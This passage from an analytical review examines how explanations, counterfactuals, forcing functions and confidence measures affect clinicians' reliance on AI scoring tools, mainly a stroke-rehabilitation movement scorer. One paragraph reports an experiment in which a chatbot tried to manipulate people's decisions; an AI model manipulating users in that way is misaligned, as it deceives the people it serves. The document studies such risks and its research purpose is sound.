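This is very weak evidence, however. P3 chose the order himself, and nobody knows how he would have done on the same patient if he had started with the vital signs. The case may just have been hard. He may also have trusted the tool because it had just been right about the first patient, which could have happened with or without a list of features. Wang and colleagues ran the sessions to improve the design, not to measure accuracy.

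The other clinicians' caution is also hard to interpret. They were 24 to 29 years old and averaged 2.9 years of work experience, so if novices tend to reason backward, we would expect more cases like P3's. Young doctors may reason better than that account implies. But these clinicians were also using an unfamiliar tool that they didn't yet trust, with researchers in the room, and they might become less careful after a few months of mostly correct predictions.

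### Putting findings before the score

Wang and colleagues propose several changes to the display. The simplest is to show the findings before the prediction, so that the clinician can reason from the findings to a conclusion. Designers usually show the prediction and its certainty first and give the details on request.

Hiding the score in the first step works only if the findings don't reveal it. Wang and colleagues would show the feature contributions as well as the measurements in that step. But with SHAP, the contributions and the base value add up to the model's output, so a therapist who sees them all can calculate the hidden score, and one who sees three bars pointing towards a 2 can guess it. The measurements alone would reveal less, although even the choice of measurements can hint at the score if the software picks them for their influence on it.

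Another proposal is to show contributions for several diagnoses at once. Suppose a well-bent elbow adds 0.12 to the probability of a 2, adds 0.11 to the probability of a 1 and subtracts 0.23 from the probability of a 0. A therapist who sees only the 0.12 will count the elbow as support for a 2. A therapist who sees all three numbers can tell that the elbow mostly rules out a 0 and is almost no help in choosing between a 1 and a 2, which is the choice the therapist needs to make.

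Wang and colleagues also suggest displaying prior probabilities, meaning how common each diagnosis was before anyone looked at this patient's findings. A doctor who has just noticed two signs of a rare disease might then remember to consider a common one. The clinicians in the sessions liked the idea but wanted the figures for patients similar to theirs. This was reasonable because a base rate depends on whose records the developer counted. For example, half of the videos in Lee and Chew's dataset show the patient's unaffected arm, so the share of videos scored 2 probably overstates how often an affected arm reaches the mouth.

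The last proposal comes from the premortem, an exercise in which people imagine that their decision was wrong and try to explain why. A tool can help by showing which inputs would have led to a different diagnosis. One clinician found this useful for ranking possible diagnoses, even though nobody can change a patient's history. Some found the rules tedious because they were so long.

### How a tool finds a counterfactual

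A counterfactual explanation of this kind starts with a search. The software looks for an invented patient who resembles the real one but gets a different output from the model. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the method behind DiCE, the software that Lee and Chew used. It searches for a set of k counterfactuals, c₁ to cₖ, that makes this total as small as possible:

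(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) - λ₂ diversity(c₁, ..., cₖ)

Here x is the real patient's features, f is the model and y is the target output. The first term penalizes counterfactuals that don't produce y. It falls to zero once the model's output is safely past the threshold, because requiring near certainty would force needlessly large changes.

The second term keeps the counterfactuals close to the real patient. For measurements on a continuous scale, the software divides each change by how much that feature typically varies in the training data, then averages over the features. If elbow bend typically varies by 10 degrees and shoulder angle by 40, a 20-degree change counts as 2 for the elbow but only 0.5 for the shoulder. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much closeness and diversity matter.

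The third term rewards variety, since three nearly identical counterfactuals are no more useful than one. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the diversity is 1 - [1/(1 + d)]², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if d is 1.

The developer can also limit the search to changes that make sense by fixing some features and setting a range for others. Mothilal and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because the method doesn't account for how features cause one another. For example, it might suggest that a loan applicant get another degree and become younger. In the cup movement, the elbow and shoulder work together, so a counterfactual that changes only one of them may describe a movement no one would make.

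Lee and Chew used DiCE to find three counterfactuals for each movement with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. The algorithm could change only the features that SHAP had picked out, within a range taken from patients' normal movements.

In the example on their screen, the model gave a movement a 2 for range of motion. According to the text, the score would change to 0 if "MaxShoulderAbduction" fell to 0.65 and "RangeElbowFlexion" fell to 0.19. This means the model would have graded the range of motion as limited if the patient had raised the arm less far out to the side (shoulder abduction) and bent the elbow less.

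This would probably not help a therapist hesitating between a 1 and a 2. The counterfactual skips the neighbouring grade and describes a much worse movement, which the patient obviously didn't make. A search aimed at a 1 would have been more useful, because it would show how close the model came to giving that more plausible grade.

Counterfactuals can also be unstable. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) compares DiCE with a new method on several datasets by slightly altering the inputs and generating the explanations again. DiCE's counterfactuals changed more than the new method's each time. Camera jitter could therefore lead a therapist to see different explanations for two nearly identical movements.

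### Making people think first

Lee and Chew hoped that counterfactuals would act as a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such functions, which predate AI tools, to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, pause before a diagnosis or have to name an alternative before accepting the first answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied forcing functions to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people on Amazon's online labour market. For each pictured meal, participants replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by their carbohydrate content and flavour. For a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so its advice was wrong.

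Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had one of three forcing functions: they had to click to see the suggestion, make a first decision without it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
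| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions clearly reduced overreliance on this part of the task, but people who used them still did much worse where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. They also did no better than the immediate-advice group across all meals, so they must have lost some accuracy where the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 per cent on those meals. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing functions reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones.

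Buçinca and colleagues used the 30-second wait because they expected the user to form a hypothesis during it and then evaluate the explanation "to check if it supports their hypothesis", which is very close to early confirmation. A user who does this is less likely to adopt the AI's answer without thinking, but more likely to look for agreement with their own answer.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether giving people only part of an explanation would make them think as they found shortest paths through networks or corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This is evidence against the idea that fuller explanations always make people less critical. However, a therapist has no way to verify a grade that is comparable to adding up the lengths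 along a path.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six kinds of support for planning meals for people with diabetes, with 18 participants each. Asking users for their own input increased engagement, and questions from the AI may have too, but neither significantly improved accuracy, although there was much room for improvement. Before participants saw any of this support, there were 203 cases in which they first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, and they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of them. In another 264 cases where the AI was wrong, they were wrong both before and after seeing its suggestion. Some of these may have been false confirmations, but the counts don't show whether the person and the AI had made the same mistake.

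O'Sullivan and Schofield also ran a randomised trial, which didn't involve AI, of a checklist for doctors and students. The checklist told them to slow down, ask how sure they were and consider the opposite of their diagnosis, among other things. Among the 76 participants with usable answers, those given the checklist got an average of 2.8 out of 10 cases right, and those without it got 3.1, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was smaller than planned, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But the checklist group didn't take significantly longer, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through it. In the interviews, considering the opposite often led doctors to safer plans even when they kept the wrong diagnosis.

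*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to manipulate people planning a trip and a work presentation. A well-timed warning reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to reply to the warning in writing, the researchers detected no benefit over having no warning. They also cite an experiment on decisions about mental health emergencies in which forcing functions failed to counter a biased AI. These results suggest that extra effort doesn't always go into checking the advice. De Brito Duarte and Campos warn in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that explanations and forcing functions may reduce some biases and make others worse.

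### When a counterfactual confirms the score

The main objection to using counterfactuals against early confirmation is that, like feature contributions, they describe the model. Mothilal and colleagues count it as an advantage that a counterfactual is always true of the model, because the software has run the changed inputs through it. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods such as DiCE work on the trained model. If the model has learned to give the elbow too much weight, its counterfactuals will reflect that error.

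If a model ignores the trunk, changing the trunk measurements never alters its score, so the trunk never appears in a counterfactual. A therapist would have to notice that the trunk was missing, which they could also have done with an ordinary list of features.

Clinicians can also read a counterfactual as reassurance. Suppose the camera records the wrist as closer to the mouth than it was, and the tool explains that its score of 2 would have been a 1 if the wrist had stayed farther away. One therapist may check the distance in the video, but another may see the small recorded distance on the chart and feel surer of the 2. In Lee and Chew's experiment, therapists accepted fewer wrong scores when they had counterfactuals as well as features. But one of them said that the counterfactuals helped to "confirm any doubt during the assessment", which might mean investigating a doubt or just dismissing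 it.

A defender can reply that a counterfactual at least gives a condition under which the score would be different, and that a clinician can check whether that condition holds. Whether the clinician can check it depends on how the tool words it. A therapist can look for a gap of a few centimetres between wrist and mouth in the last frames of a video, but not for a "RangeElbowFlexion" of 0.19.

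## The case for teaching clinicians where the score fails

Both arguments so far depend on clinicians looking closely at every score. A third view is that this is unrealistic, and that clinicians should instead learn beforehand where the system tends to fail, then spend most of their attention on uncertain cases. For example, a therapist who knows that the stroke tool makes more errors on compensation could pass quickly over a clear score for range of motion and spend the time watching the patient's trunk.

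Regulators want clinicians to approve AI outputs, but BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that clinicians already work "at the limits of time and attention". People also become less watchful when errors are rare, and AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may miss the few mistakes a usually accurate model makes. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes the researcher Ratwani on a study in which 75 per cent of physicians missed an error in an AI-written message.

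Clinicians can't rely on their own doubts to decide which scores to check. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI tool were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the tool was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong, but their confidence wasn't related to the tool's accuracy.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Price that hospitals and regulators give clinicians a clear, limited role in oversight, along with training and continued monitoring of the tool. In the long run, Price would like regulators to evaluate some systems for use without constant oversight by clinicians. Teaching therapists where a scoring tool fails fits the short-term proposal, but someone first has to work out what they need to know.

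### What health professionals wanted to know

Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed ten stroke therapists, a speech therapist, a medical social worker and four students. (Onboarding is the period when people first get to know a system, and XAI is explainable AI.) The researchers began with a tutorial on how the stroke tool turns joint positions into scores, which patients supplied the data, and how well the model matched a therapist's grades.

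Participants then saw a new patient's measurements and guessed the AI's three outputs: whether the range of motion was full, whether the movement was smooth and whether the patient compensated. Only three of the 16 guessed all three correctly. They averaged 1.8 correct answers, and tossing a coin for each would average 1.5. People with more experience of recent technology did no better. A tutorial on how a model works evidently doesn't teach people to predict its outputs, which they would need to do to anticipate its mistakes.

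Most participants couldn't say what F1 score would be good enough. One suggested that 70 to 80 per cent might be enough if therapists made the final assessment, but that a tool working alone would need at least 95 per cent. Participants wanted to compare the tool's performance with how often therapists agree with one another. They also asked how it handled difficult movements, borderline cases and awkward recordings, such as those with another person in view. A list of the tool's weak spots would answer these last questions much better than an average F1 score.

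Participants also wanted a trial period, because they learn to trust colleagues by working with them. A trial would show therapists how the tool behaves. One participant planned to use the trial to check "whether AI outputs are similar to what therapists consider", but that comparison would miss any mistakes the AI and therapists share. Including cases with reference grades would reveal those mistakes too.

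Lee and colleagues asked the stroke therapists which explanation would be most useful for getting to know the tool. Examples of similar patients came first (36.7 per cent), ahead of counterfactuals (35.0) and feature evidence (28.3). The percentages fit a system that gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, in which case examples led counterfactuals by only one point out of 60.

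### Learning from similar patients

In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) built a display around such examples. It shows the current movement as a dot on a map, surrounded by the most similar movements from the training data (five by default). A therapist can click on a neighbouring dot to see an image of that patient, or hover over it to see the patient's condition, how well the model scored that patient and how far therapists agreed. If the model did badly on the neighbours, the therapist has a reason to doubt its score for the current patient.

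Sixteen therapists assessed eight movements with feature evidence alone and eight with the examples added. The AI's score was wrong for four of the eight movements in each condition. The therapists graded each movement before and after seeing the AI's output. The table gives their average F1 against the reference grades.

| Cases | Features only: before | Features only: after | With examples: before | With examples: after |
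|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Score right | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Score wrong | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Wrong scores lowered the therapists' F1 by 0.11 with features alone and by 0.07 with the examples added. The smaller decline may be a real benefit of the examples, but Lee and colleagues report no test of the difference between the two declines. The therapists had also done better in the examples condition before they saw any AI output, so the two conditions didn't start from equal performance.

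The share of right decisions barely rose, from 88.9 per cent with features alone to 89.6 per cent with examples, a difference of about one assessment if each therapist's eight movements count once each. (In another copy of the paper, Lee and colleagues give the gain as 2.7 points, which doesn't match the percentages in their own table.) Therapists took less time with the examples, 45 seconds per assessment compared with 60.

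Lee and colleagues present this as a study of onboarding, but they describe no separate lesson before the assessments. The therapists could look up neighbours for the cases they were grading. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether someone who has learned a tool's weak spots will recognise them later without the map.

### Two measures of confidence

A tool needs a measure of how likely each score is to be right so that it can direct attention to uncertain cases. *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (Lee and Tok, 2025) compared several such measures on the cup-to-mouth task. The most common measure is the maximum class probability. If the network gives a movement a probability of 0.05 for a score of 0, 0.25 for a 1 and 0.70 for a 2, the tool displays a 2 with 70 per cent confidence.

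Lee and Tok preferred a measure based on distance. Inside the network, each movement becomes a list of numbers, which the software can treat as a point in space. Averaging the points for all the training movements with the same grade gives a centre for that grade. The software then measures the distance d from a new movement to each centre and converts it to a closeness, using the largest distance, dmax:

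closeness = 1 - d/dmax

A function called softmax turns the three values into confidence scores that add up to 1:

confidence in a grade = e^(closeness to that grade) / sum of e^(closeness) over all grades

For example, a movement might be at distances of 2, 6 and 10 from the centres for grades 2, 1 and 0, with a maximum distance of 10. The closeness values are then 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Softmax turns these into about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the confidence in grade 2 is 47 per cent.

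This scale is much narrower than it looks. The highest confidence the formula can give is e/(e + 1 + 1), or 58 per cent, for a movement exactly at one centre and as far as possible from the other two. A therapist used to ordinary percentages might read that as little better than a coin toss.

The narrow scale also distorts Lee and Tok's comparison of the measures. They replaced the model's score with a therapist's grade whenever the confidence fell below a threshold, and repeated this for 21 thresholds from 0 to 1. On the stroke survivors' data, the average F1 was 0.918 with the distance measure and 0.853 with the maximum class probability. But at nine of those thresholds, from 0.60 upwards, every distance-based confidence score is too low, so the therapist grades every case. If the therapist's grades are the reference grades, the F1 is then 1. The model's own F1 was 0.828, so the average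 would be at least:

(9 × 1 + 12 × 0.828) / 21 = 0.90

The distance measure would reach 0.90 even if it were useless at picking out errors. It may still be the better measure, but to find out, Lee and Tok would need to have the therapist review the same number of cases under each measure.

### Choosing which cases to delegate

Lee and Tok also built a tool for deciding which cases to leave to the AI. The user picks a confidence threshold, sees how accurate the model was on cases above that threshold that were held back from training, and chooses which new cases to delegate. In their example, the model was right in only 54.55 per cent of the cases above a threshold of 60 per cent. A therapist who sees this learns that 60 per cent confidence isn't a good reason to skip the video.

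The experiment had 29 participants: nine therapists with more than a year's experience in stroke rehabilitation and 20 novices, who were students or other health workers. The analysis excluded two novices for very short sessions or incomplete records, leaving 27 participants. One group explored thresholds before delegating cases, while the other delegated straight away with a default threshold of 40 per cent.

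Each participant used two displays and reviewed 14 cases with each, ten with correct scores and four with incorrect ones. Both displays included feature evidence. One display gave the maximum class probability as a number. The other showed the distance-based confidence on a map, with similar patients that participants could inspect, as in the 2024 study. Any advantage of the second display could therefore come from the similar patients rather than the confidence measure.

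### What is left of the 8.2-point gain

Lee and Tok's main result is that participants made 74.3 per cent of decisions correctly with the distance display and 66.1 per cent with the number, a gain of 8.2 points. The table compares these results with how participants did before seeing the AI's output. The counts of accepted scores follow from the published percentages and the number of cases.

| | Number | Distance display |
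|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI | 67% | 71% |
| Correct after seeing the AI | 66.1% | 74.3% |
| Therapists only, before and after | 71%, 69% | 80%, 77% |
| Right scores accepted | 214 of 270 | 238 of 270 |
| Wrong scores accepted | 49 of 108 | 53 of 108 |

About half of the gain came before the AI's output could have had any effect. Accuracy then fell by about 1 point with the number and rose by about 3 with the distance display. Lee and Tok don't report whether this smaller advantage for the distance display, around 4 points, is statistically significant. Someone who copied every score would have been right in 10 of 14 cases (71.4 per cent).

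The therapists got slightly worse with both displays. These declines amount to only a few decisions out of 126, so they don't show that the tool harms therapists, but they don't suggest that it helps them either. The novices improved from 66 to 72 per cent with the distance display, so the overall improvement came from people with little experience of the task.

Participants also didn't get better at rejecting wrong scores. They accepted 88 per cent of the right scores with the distance display, up from 79 per cent with the number. They also accepted 49 per cent of the wrong scores, up from 45 per cent. The increase for wrong scores could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but it is in the wrong direction for a display meant to encourage analytical review. Participants seem to have relied more on the AI in general, which improved their accuracy because most of the scores were right.

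Lee and Tok also report that participants changed more of their decisions to correct ones with the distance display (40.5 per cent, compared with 33.3). These figures are hard to interpret. If 71 per cent of decisions were correct to begin with, at most 29 per cent could have changed from wrong to right, so the researchers must have counted changes in some other way. The abstract also reports that incorrect changes fell by 7.14 points, but this figure comes only from the group that explored thresholds. Across all participants, the fall was 2.1 points and not significant.

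These results provide only modest evidence that a richer display makes novices more willing to accept a mostly accurate tool. They don't establish that the display helps clinicians tell right scores from wrong ones.

The results for exploring thresholds are somewhat more encouraging. With the numerical display, people who had explored thresholds accepted 15 of 40 wrong scores, while the others accepted 34 of 68. Those who had explored thresholds accepted about as many of the right scores (81 per cent, compared with 78), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. We would expect this pattern if a lesson on the model's reliability helped.

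However, the explorers' overall accuracy was almost the same as the other group's (66.4 per cent, compared with 66.0). They appear to have rejected some wrong scores but then chosen another wrong grade. The group was also very small. Lee and Tok write that it had 12 people, but their percentages fit only ten, three of whom were therapists. The difference in accepting wrong scores was smaller with the distance display.

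Exploring thresholds may also take longer. Participants who explored them averaged 716 seconds on a set of cases with the AI, compared with 391 for the others. A clinic might accept a long lesson if therapists had to take it only once, but the time saved on later cases would have to make up for it. Lee and Tok didn't follow participants for long enough to find out whether it would.

### Errors the model is sure about

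If clinicians review only uncertain cases, nobody reviews the errors that the model makes with high confidence. For example, if the camera misplaces the wrist, the recorded movement may lie close to the centre for grade 2. The distance measure will then give it high confidence, and the class probability will probably be high too. Both measures rely on the recorded movement, so neither can be expected to detect a plausible recording error.

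A newer system for stroke assessment may be overconfident. Ahmed and Rikakis (2026), in *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation*, combined 692 models to grade movements from 0 to 3 and refer doubtful cases to clinicians. The system graded 94.2 per cent of 788 exercises correctly, with an average uncertainty of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that uncertainty were well calibrated, the system would have been wrong in at most 2.3 per cent of cases. It was wrong in 5.8 per cent, so its uncertainty was too low if both figures describe the same predictions.

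Teaching can also give clinicians too much confidence in cases outside the known weak spots. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI, before any wrong ones. They then did far worse on mammograms with wrong suggestions than on those with correct ones. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell how much harm this did. But it would be unwise to introduce a tool by showing only its successes.

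Defenders of selective review can reply that developers can warn clinicians about the kinds of movement on which a model tends to fail, as well as flagging scores with low confidence. The errors of Ahmed and Rikakis's system clustered between grades 2 and 3, where a movement is almost normal. Four clinicians who had not helped develop the system agreed with nearly all its scores of 0, 1 and 2, but with only 67 per cent of its 3s. A therapist could learn to check every 3 carefully, whatever confidence the system assigns to it.

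This won't always produce a right answer, since experts also disagree about near-normal movements. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check, so clinicians may also be most tempted to accept the AI's score in cases like these.

The defenders' better reply is that clinicians who review every score also miss some confident errors. If a tool makes 60 errors in 1,000 scores, a hurried clinician who reviews them all might catch a quarter of the errors, or 15. If the 200 least certain scores contain 30 of the errors, and a clinician with more time for each score catches 60 per cent of those, the total is 18. But if the extra time raises the catch rate only to 40 per cent, the total is 12, and selective review catches fewer errors than full review. Lee and Tok didn't report results separately for delegated and reviewed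 cases, so their study doesn't show which scenario is more realistic.

A clinic can also check a random sample of the confident scores, similar to the regular audits that participants in the 2024 interviews wanted after the trial period. If 5 per cent of confident scores are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Most of the other errors would still go unnoticed, but therapists could discover a weak spot that nobody had taught them. This only works if whoever checks the sample grades the videos without seeing the scores.

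## Whether feature evidence helps clinicians catch wrong scores

Experiments that report results separately for right and wrong scores suggest that explanations often change how willing people are to accept a score, but less often change how well people tell right scores from wrong ones.

### An experiment with mostly wrong scores

Lee and Chew's experiment on the stroke tool is small, but it covers the exact task and kind of evidence at issue. They tested seven therapists, who had worked in stroke rehabilitation for about 13 years on average, and ten university students with no experience of it. Everyone used two screens. One showed the AI's score with the radar chart of three features, and the other added counterfactual explanations. On each screen, participants graded eight movements from the video alone, then saw the AI's output and gave a final grade.

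On each screen, three of the eight scores were right and five were wrong. The scores were real outputs of the network, but Lee and Chew chose the cases, so it was wrong far more often than in their earlier tests. With each screen, the therapists together saw 35 wrong scores and 21 right ones, and the laypeople saw 50 wrong and 30 right.

The experiment tests what counterfactuals add to feature evidence. Because neither screen showed a score without features, it can't determine what feature evidence adds to a score alone.

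Wrong scores made both groups worse. The table shows the change in F1, on a scale of 100, from the first grade to the final one.

| After a wrong score | Features only | Features and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | -8.6 | -2.8 |
| Laypeople | -18.0 | -14.0 |

The therapists' accuracy fell less than the laypeople's, as we would expect if knowing how patients move helps people reject a wrong score. Counterfactuals seem to have made the drop smaller for both groups. But even with them, therapists graded these movements slightly less accurately after seeing the AI's output than they had from the video.

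With features alone, wrong scores also increased agreement among participants, by 1.4 points for therapists and 8.0 for laypeople. Accuracy fell at the same time, which suggests that some participants converged on the same wrong grade. With counterfactuals, agreement fell by 7.9 points for therapists and 15.25 for laypeople. That is better than converging on a mistake, but agreement should tend to rise when people recognise an error and correct it.

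### Fewer wrong scores accepted, and fewer right ones

Lee and Chew state in their abstract that counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong scores by 21 per cent. That figure is the difference in correct decisions (29 of 136) across all cases, including those with right scores. The table separates right scores from wrong ones. Lee and Chew give the differences as shares of all decisions, and the numbers of right and wrong scores follow from the study design.

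| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores accepted | 11 fewer of 35 | 28 fewer of 50 | 39 fewer of 85 |
| Right scores accepted | 6 fewer of 21 | 4 fewer of 30 | 10 fewer of 51 |
| Correct decisions | 5 more of 56 | 24 more of 80 | 29 more of 136 |

Overreliance in the strict sense, accepting wrong scores, fell by 46 percentage points (39 fewer acceptances in 85 chances), much more than the abstract suggests. But people also rejected more correct scores, which the single figure of 21 per cent does not show.

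Among the therapists, acceptance fell by 31 points for wrong scores and by 29 points for right ones. This looks more like general doubt than a better ability to tell wrong scores from right ones, because a therapist who ignored the content of the counterfactuals and trusted every score less would produce almost the same result. The therapists' net gain of five correct decisions was also not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

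The laypeople's results look much better, as their acceptance fell by 56 points for wrong scores and only 13 for right ones. However, these counts are hard to reconcile with the F1 results. Laypeople's F1 after wrong scores fell by 18 points on one screen and 14 on the other, a difference of only 4, compared with about 6 for therapists. F1 isn't the share of correct decisions, but it is surprising that such a large change in acceptance affected it so little.

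Two things probably explain why the F1 losses and the counts differ. First, the F1 losses compare each person's first and final grades, while the counts compare final decisions between the two screens. If participants already disagreed with more of the wrong scores on the counterfactual screen when they had seen only the video, the counts would include a difference that existed before anyone read the counterfactuals. Second, Lee and Chew appear to count every rejected wrong score as a correct decision, even if the person then chose another wrong grade.

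### When extra doubt pays

A tool that makes people reject more scores, whether right or wrong, will help if most of its scores are wrong and do harm otherwise. The counts above allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong scores at which the benefit and harm are equal, though Lee and Chew didn't make this calculation.

Let w be the share of scores that are wrong. For therapists, adding counterfactuals gains 0.314 correct decisions for every wrong score (11/35) and loses 0.286 for every right one (6/21). The gain is larger than the loss when:

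0.314 × w > 0.286 × (1 - w)

w > 0.286 / (0.286 + 0.314) = 0.48

Therapists would benefit only if more than about 48 per cent of the scores were wrong. For laypeople, the losses are 4/30 and the gains 28/50, so the break-even point is about 19 per cent. Both groups benefited in the experiment because 62.5 per cent of the scores were wrong.

Suppose instead that a clinic's tool is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Out of 100 scores, the therapists would reject about 6 more of the 20 wrong ones but also about 23 more of the 80 right ones, for a net loss of 17 correct decisions. Laypeople would reject about 11 more wrong scores and about 11 more right ones, so their number of correct decisions would stay roughly the same.

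This calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate tool. Therapists who kept finding that the tool was right would probably become less suspicious, which would reduce the loss. The calculation also assumes that everyone who rejects a wrong score then picks the right grade. If some don't, the break-even point is higher. And it treats accepting a wrong score and rejecting a right one as equally harmful.

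The sample is also tiny. If the therapists had rejected three fewer right scores, their break-even point would have been 31 per cent, and if they had rejected three more, it would have been 58 per cent. The calculation therefore shows only that a benefit measured with mostly wrong scores may disappear or reverse with a tool that is usually right, not that counterfactuals would harm therapists' work.

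### Lower trust and slower decisions

Participants rated their trust in the tool at about 74 out of 100 with features alone and about 45 with counterfactuals. Since 3 of the 8 scores were right (37.5 per cent), Lee and Chew suggest that counterfactuals helped people estimate the model's accuracy. But participants were asked whether they could trust the tool's scores and analysis, not how many scores were right. Anything that made them like the tool less would also have brought their trust ratings closer to 37.5.

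Participants probably liked the counterfactual screen less. They rated it less useful, more effortful and more frustrating, and one therapist said the text "could be more confusing". But when asked directly which screen they preferred, they split evenly. A trust rating of 45 would be less suitable in a clinic that used the same network on ordinary patients, because the network makes far fewer mistakes on them.

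Therapists took 49 seconds per movement with features alone and 70 with counterfactuals, while laypeople took 63 and 80. Participants may have spent the extra time on analytical review, but they also had more to read, including labels such as "MaxShoulderAbduction". Total time doesn't show whether a therapist went back to the video or reread a confusing sentence.

Lee and Chew also assumed early confirmation when they designed the experiment, rather than measuring it. They put features on both screens because therapists use features to find evidence and confirm their assessments. They recorded grades, times and opinions, but not whether therapists stopped looking once they found a feature that fitted. Their counts don't separate false confirmations from cases where the AI changed a therapist's mind. The results fit early confirmation, but they would look the same if therapists had deferred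 to the AI.

### An explanation that should have looked wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) compared an AI's output alone with the same output plus an explanation, which Lee and Chew did not do. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The AI models are old, but the trial remains useful because it was large, randomised and deliberately included misleading outputs.

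The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

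The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The equivalent in the stroke tool would be a score of 2 for range of motion based mainly on the patient's height. If reviewing a model's reasons helps clinicians catch errors at all, it should help here, because they can see that the reason is irrelevant without measuring anything. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant these explanations to be obvious.

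| Change from a baseline accuracy of 73.0% (points) | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | -11.3 | -9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased predictions by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of additional harm to 7.2 points of benefit. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even 7.2 points would have left about a third of the harm. Jabbour and colleagues are justified in concluding that the heatmaps were not an adequate safeguard.

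The trial is weaker evidence against the named measurements that therapists see. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand an explanation before they can use it to judge the model. Some may have taken a bright patch over the spine as a quirk of the display, whereas "patient's height" in a list of reasons would be harder to explain away. The clinicians were also fairly young (median age 34) and answered an online survey without a patient present.

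### Skin lesions, lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation in a more recent experiment with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

Each participant saw one of four displays. The simplest gave only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three also included either a heatmap, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs.

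| Change in lay people's accuracy (points) | Prediction only | Heatmap | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | -14.6 | -15.3 | -17.0 | -21.1 |

Every explanation increased both the benefit of right predictions and the harm of wrong ones, though heatmaps did so only slightly. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Lee and Chew's therapists showed the opposite pattern, accepting fewer right scores and fewer wrong ones. Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so it would improve overall accuracy as long as less than about 42 per cent of predictions were wrong. Only 2 of the 12 predictions were wrong, so written explanations improved accuracy overall, even though they made people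 worse at resisting the AI's mistakes.

A written explanation can mislead people even when it describes a real feature. The AI classed one photograph of an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, with the explanation that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and this mole did look irregular. A lay person who checked the photograph would have found the feature and probably felt surer of the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming such a feature may lead people to reinterpret an ambiguous image to fit it. This closely resembles early confirmation, but it is the researchers' interpretation and they didn't measure the effect directly.

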